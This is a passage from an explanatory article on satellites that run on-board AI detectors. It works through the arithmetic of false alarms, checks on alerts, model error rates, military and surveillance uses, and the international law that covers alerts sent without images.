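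The partners did not explain what "act" means. It most plausibly means pointing a sensor, and engineers have reasonable ways to make that safe. *Satellite Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI in satellite constellations, recommends that a language model only propose an action. Conventional software would then check the proposal against physical limits such as temperature, and flight software or a ground operator would authorize it under preset rules. These checks can stop a satellite from overheating, but they can't establish whether the ship that prompted the action exists.

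Generating written explanations also makes a system slower. In a hardware test, *SAT-Edge-Agent* measured average waits of 16 and 29 seconds for the first word of a written answer, while the detector accounted for only 2% to 3% of the total time. The paper describes such delays as unsuitable for time-critical control. An urgent alert should therefore contain the detector's result, with any written explanation sent later.

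### Why most alerts could be false

Suppose a satellite analyzes 100,000 image tiles in a day, and ten of them contain a real event, such as a ship that has switched off its tracking signal. The model detects 95% of real events and raises a false alarm on only 0.1% of the other tiles. The share of alerts that are real is:

real alerts ÷ (real alerts + false alerts) = (10 × 0.95) ÷ (10 × 0.95 + 99,990 × 0.001) ≈ 8.7%

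The coast guard gets nine or ten true alerts and about 100 false ones, so roughly one alert in twelve is real, even though the model classifies about 99.9% of the tiles correctly. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. When events are very rare, even a tiny error rate on the tiles without one produces more false alarms than real detections.

One camera records 100,000 tiles, or 250 of the coast guard's scenes, in about six minutes. If each satellite in a fleet of fifty recorded that many once a day, and events were equally common, users would get about 5,000 false alerts and 475 real ones daily.

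The operator can reduce false alarms by requiring a higher confidence score before the satellite sends an alert. For half of the alerts to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%, a tenth of the original, without any loss of detection. But with a stricter threshold, the satellite usually misses more real events too.

Lasserre told Kratos that the system will produce false positives and false negatives, and described it as a "broad net" that shows analysts where to look first. The model in the example is excellent for that purpose, because an analyst who checks about 110 tiles instead of 100,000 will find 95% of the events. It becomes dangerous only if someone treats each alert as a confirmed event, and the slogan about sending "the event" encourages that.

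### How to check an alert

Each of the main remedies costs some time:

| Check | Typical added delay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Second sensor on the same satellite | Seconds, if it sees the same place | Both sensors may make the same mistake |
| Second pass | 23 minutes with fifty suitable satellites, nearly two hours with ten | The ship may have left |
| Image clip sent with the alert | Under a second for a 10-kilobyte thumbnail, 32 seconds for the 0.4-megabyte crop | A small clip may leave out the surroundings |
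| Human reviewer | About a minute, plus any queue | Reviewers get tired and may trust the model too much |

The delays for clips assume a relay speed of 100 kilobits per second, as before.

If a second sensor rejects 95% of the false alerts and confirms 90% of the real ones, about five false and eight or nine real alerts remain, so nearly two in three are real. This estimate assumes the sensors make different mistakes. A breaking wave that looks like a boat to a camera emits no radio signal, so a radio receiver could help catch the error. But a smuggler can turn off a boat's radar and radio, so the lack of a signal doesn't prove there is no boat.

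Human review is practical if something filters the alerts first. At a minute each, the fleet's 5,475 daily alerts would take 91 hours to review, which is work for about twelve people on eight-hour shifts. After filtering by the second sensor, about 680 alerts would remain, which two people could review if they came at convenient times. Covering the whole day would take more staff.

Sending a thumbnail and having a person review the alert together add little more than a minute. That breaks the promise of an alert "within seconds", but the wait for a satellite matters much more. Even with fifty suitable satellites, one takes 12 to 23 minutes on average to reach a watched place after an event, so a minute of review adds less than a tenth to the total. Most civilian uses therefore have no good reason to skip the review.

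None of these checks recovers an event that the model missed. In the example, the model misses one every two days. The operator could send down a random 1% of the unflagged tiles for people to inspect, but they would find a missed event only about once every 200 days. Regularly testing the satellites on ships and controlled fires at known positions would be better.

*Orbit-AWARE* proposes a slower check that improves the model. The satellite sends a few representative observations, along with the time, place and model version. People on the ground return corrected labels and ask for more examples from conditions the satellite has rarely seen. Other satellites can also report when their predictions disagree. This process takes several contacts with the ground, so it would be too slow to correct a current alert, but it could prevent the same mistake in later ones.

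### How often the models are wrong

The partners have not published error rates for Altair, so the best evidence comes from other systems. High scores can be misleading because they depend on how common the target is in the test images. The detector in the example would get an F1 score of 97% on a test in which half of the tiles contain an event, but 16% on the 100,000 tiles, where only ten do.

#### Ships that hide their position

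Researchers usually test these detectors on ships that broadcast their position and assume ships that don't broadcast look similar. In 2024, a team led by the nonprofit Global Fishing Watch compared several years of images from Europe's Sentinel-1 radar satellites with ships' broadcasts. The team's model detected most large ships but missed many under 25 meters, which are small relative to the radar's resolution. Altair's sharper sensors could detect small boats better, though they cover much less sea at a time.

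The team also found that about three-quarters of the world's industrial fishing vessels do not appear in public tracking data. Many are not legally required to broadcast their positions, because international rules mainly cover large ships and passenger ships. A correct alert about a "dark ship" may therefore reveal nothing suspicious.

#### Wildfires

Fire is easier to detect because it emits strong infrared light. In a 2016 evaluation of NASA's MODIS sensors, about 1.2% of daytime fire detections worldwide were false when checked against sharper images taken at the same time. MODIS has pixels about a kilometer wide, so it misses many small fires, which are the ones a fire service most wants to catch early. Altair's sensors should detect smaller fires, but they may also produce more false alarms from hot roofs and factory chimneys.

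Thales Alenia Space's engineers measured a 94.7% F1 score on their test board. This score measures how accurately the system detects burning pixels rather than how accurate its alerts are, so it does not show how many false alarms a satellite would raise over thousands of square kilometers of unburned forest.

#### Port security

Port security involves different tasks, each with its own error rate. Finding ships in a harbor is fairly easy, and false alarms matter less for this task because ships are common. Deciding which ships are behaving suspiciously is much harder, and reviewers may disagree about the right answer.

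A vision-language model could try to answer such questions, but results so far are weak. *Enabling Near-realtime Remote Sensing via Satellite-Ground Collaboration of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested two models on RSVQA, a set of questions about satellite and aerial images. The smaller model, with two billion parameters, got 55.9% right and was the only one that would fit on a Jetson computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. The larger, a seven-billion-parameter model standing in for one on the ground, got 68.0%. Many RSVQA questions have yes-or-no answers, so the smaller model may have done only modestly better than guessing. YAM-9's computer has enough memory for the larger model, but that model still got almost a third of the questions wrong.

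*OmniEarth* (2026) tested 19 vision-language models on 28 tasks, using 9,295 images and 44,210 manually checked instructions. It found persistent weaknesses in fine detail, reasoning and robustness, all of which matter in a crowded port. Newer models may do better, but the partners would need to show that on images from their own cameras.

Tests in orbit do not always use new images. When Du and colleagues ran their image model on the Space Station, the camera had a power fault, so they used images sent up from the ground. The results matched those on the ground almost exactly, which showed that the computer worked but added little evidence about the model's accuracy on live images.

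### Defense customers and surveillance

None of the first applications the partners listed in Paris is openly military, and they have not named an armed force as a customer of the expanded fleet. But the French defense ministry is already among the users of the CNES contract, and Orbitworks lists defense first among the applications on its website. In Gulf Business' *Orbitworks' Ralph Koyess on the firm's goal to deliver sovereign satellite capabilities*, Koyess grouped national security with disaster response and resource monitoring as good uses for Altair's sensors and on-board AI.

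Loft's other work is more explicitly military. In February 2025, Loft Orbital (2025) announced a joint constellation with Helsing, a European defense company that makes attack drones. On-board AI would "detect, identify, and classify military assets", track troop movements and support tactical decisions. The companies were investing their own money and planned to launch the satellites in 2026. According to Helsing's *Loft Orbital's YAM-6 satellite serves as on-orbit testbed*, Helsing has also run software on YAM-6 that detects and characterizes radio signals, as a step toward military signals intelligence.

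Loft has a subsidiary for classified American programs. Segal describes the target-recognition test on YAM-3 as a prototype for "sensor-to-shooter" work, in which a detection passes quickly to whoever can attack the target. This test is the closest public example to the last row of the table of freedoms, though it is a prototype for passing on data, not for attacking automatically.

Government radar programs provide more military work. European Spaceflight's *CNES Awards Loft Orbital Contract for French Radar Imaging Demo* reports that French budget papers list DESIR, the radar project that Loft leads, under dual-use research. Mid-East.Info's *EDGE and Orbitworks Localise Satellite Integration Capabilities* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the Emirati defense group EDGE, through its space company Fada, hired Orbitworks to help assemble and test radar satellites for the UAE. Because the partners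 already have military customers, they will very likely offer Altair-Next Gen's services to armed forces, though none of these contracts makes it a weapons program.

Non-military customers could also use the system for surveillance. Lasserre told Fernholz that a user could ask a satellite to "monitor this border for me" and report anything "suspicious". Lasserre also told Kratos that a human will always set the conditions for an alert. But if the condition is anything "suspicious", the model determines what qualifies.

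Half-meter pixels are too coarse to recognize a person, but they can show a new camp, a boat leaving a beach or vehicles gathering outside a building. Analysts' time has limited how many such places a government can watch. On-board AI loosens that limit, which makes the service useful both to a fire agency and to a government that wants to track migrants or protesters. ScienceAlert cited the level of surveillance as a concern about the NASA test on YAM-9.

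### The same detector for rescue and targeting

A rescue service and a navy can use the same ship detector because both need a position, a time, a ship type and a confidence score. The model has no information about what the user will do with the alert. A ship traveling at 15 knots moves less than 80 meters in ten seconds, so an alert that recent could direct either a lifeboat or an armed drone to it. The drone would still need its own sensor to find the ship on arrival.

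Rescue services and navies should set the detector's threshold differently. A rescue service can accept many false alarms, because a wasted flight does far less harm than a missed shipwreck. But a navy choosing a target needs very few, because a false alarm could lead it to kill a fishing crew. If the application store sells a detector with a fixed threshold, that threshold will be wrong for at least one of them.

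Kongsberg, a Norwegian defense company, openly plans a constellation with Helsing for "intelligence, surveillance, and targeting" by 2029, separate from Loft's. Because the purpose is stated, governments can at least set the right test before they buy. A general-purpose detector, by contrast, could be switched from sea rescue to targeting without anyone testing it again.

### Whether faster alerts help

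The case for speed is strongest in disasters. *AI-Enabled Onboard Edge Computing for Satellite Intelligence in Disaster Management*, from UN-SPIDER, the United Nations program for using satellites in emergencies, argues that sending large volumes of raw data to the ground can weaken early warnings and slow the response. A fire spreading at one kilometer an hour advances 500 meters in thirty minutes, so firefighters who arrive half an hour sooner may face a fire they can still put out.

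Fast fire alerts can be useful even if most are false, because a fire service can look at a thumbnail, call a lookout or check another satellite before it sends a crew. These checks take minutes, and a false alarm does limited harm. If the service sent crews without checking, repeated false alarms would probably lead it to ignore later alerts.

The case against unverifiable alerts is strongest in a military crisis. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because five missiles seemed too few for a first strike, and ground radar later showed nothing. The satellites had probably mistaken sunlight on clouds for rocket exhaust. If the alert had gone straight to the people who could retaliate, there would have been less time to question it.

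Supporters of faster alerts can point out that Altair is not a nuclear warning system and that Petrov's case shows a human check working. They can also argue that old images cause mistakes. If a commander attacks a building based on a six-hour-old image, a family may have moved in since. That is a strong reason to want fresh information, but an alert such as "vehicle, 91%" would not show the family either, so the commander needs a recent image as well as a recent alert.

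Deleting the images also makes it harder to assign blame after a mistake, because investigators have only a line of text. With the image, they can establish whether the model, the reviewer or the commander was at fault. Users who may use force in response to alerts should insist that the satellite keep every image that led to an alert until it has been sent to the ground.

### What international law covers

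International law allows a state to photograph another from orbit without its consent. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty bans nuclear weapons in orbit but not military observation, and makes states responsible for what their companies do in space.

The UN General Assembly adopted principles in 1986 on remote sensing for natural resources, land use and the environment. They do not cover military intelligence and are not binding in themselves. Under them, states should pass on useful information to countries facing a natural disaster as promptly as possible, so a government that gets an alert about a wildfire across the border should share it, even if its neighbor is not a customer.

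The principles also give an observed country access to data about its territory on reasonable terms. But they define "primary data" as raw data that a satellite has sent to the ground, so if an Altair satellite sends only an alert and deletes the image, there is no primary data to request. The alert would probably count as "analysed information", which the observed country can request only if a participating state holds it.

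The UN Charter prohibits the use of force except in self-defense or with the Security Council's authorization. In the 2003 *Oil Platforms* case, the International Court of Justice required the United States to prove that it had suffered an armed attack before it could rely on self-defense. An alert whose image no longer exists would be poor evidence of such an attack.

During a war, attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. France and the UAE have accepted this duty in the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, and customary rules impose much the same duty at sea. The law does not set a maximum error rate, require an image or specify how a human must review an alert. But what is feasible depends on the technology, so if a satellite can send a thumbnail in under a second, a commander will find it hard to argue that there was no time to look at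 one.

The law of war can also affect Altair's civilian customers. A satellite that makes an effective contribution to military action, for instance by supplying target locations, can become a lawful target. The partners plan to run many customers' programs on the same satellites, so a fire service could lose its alerts in a war if an enemy attacked a satellite it shared with a navy.
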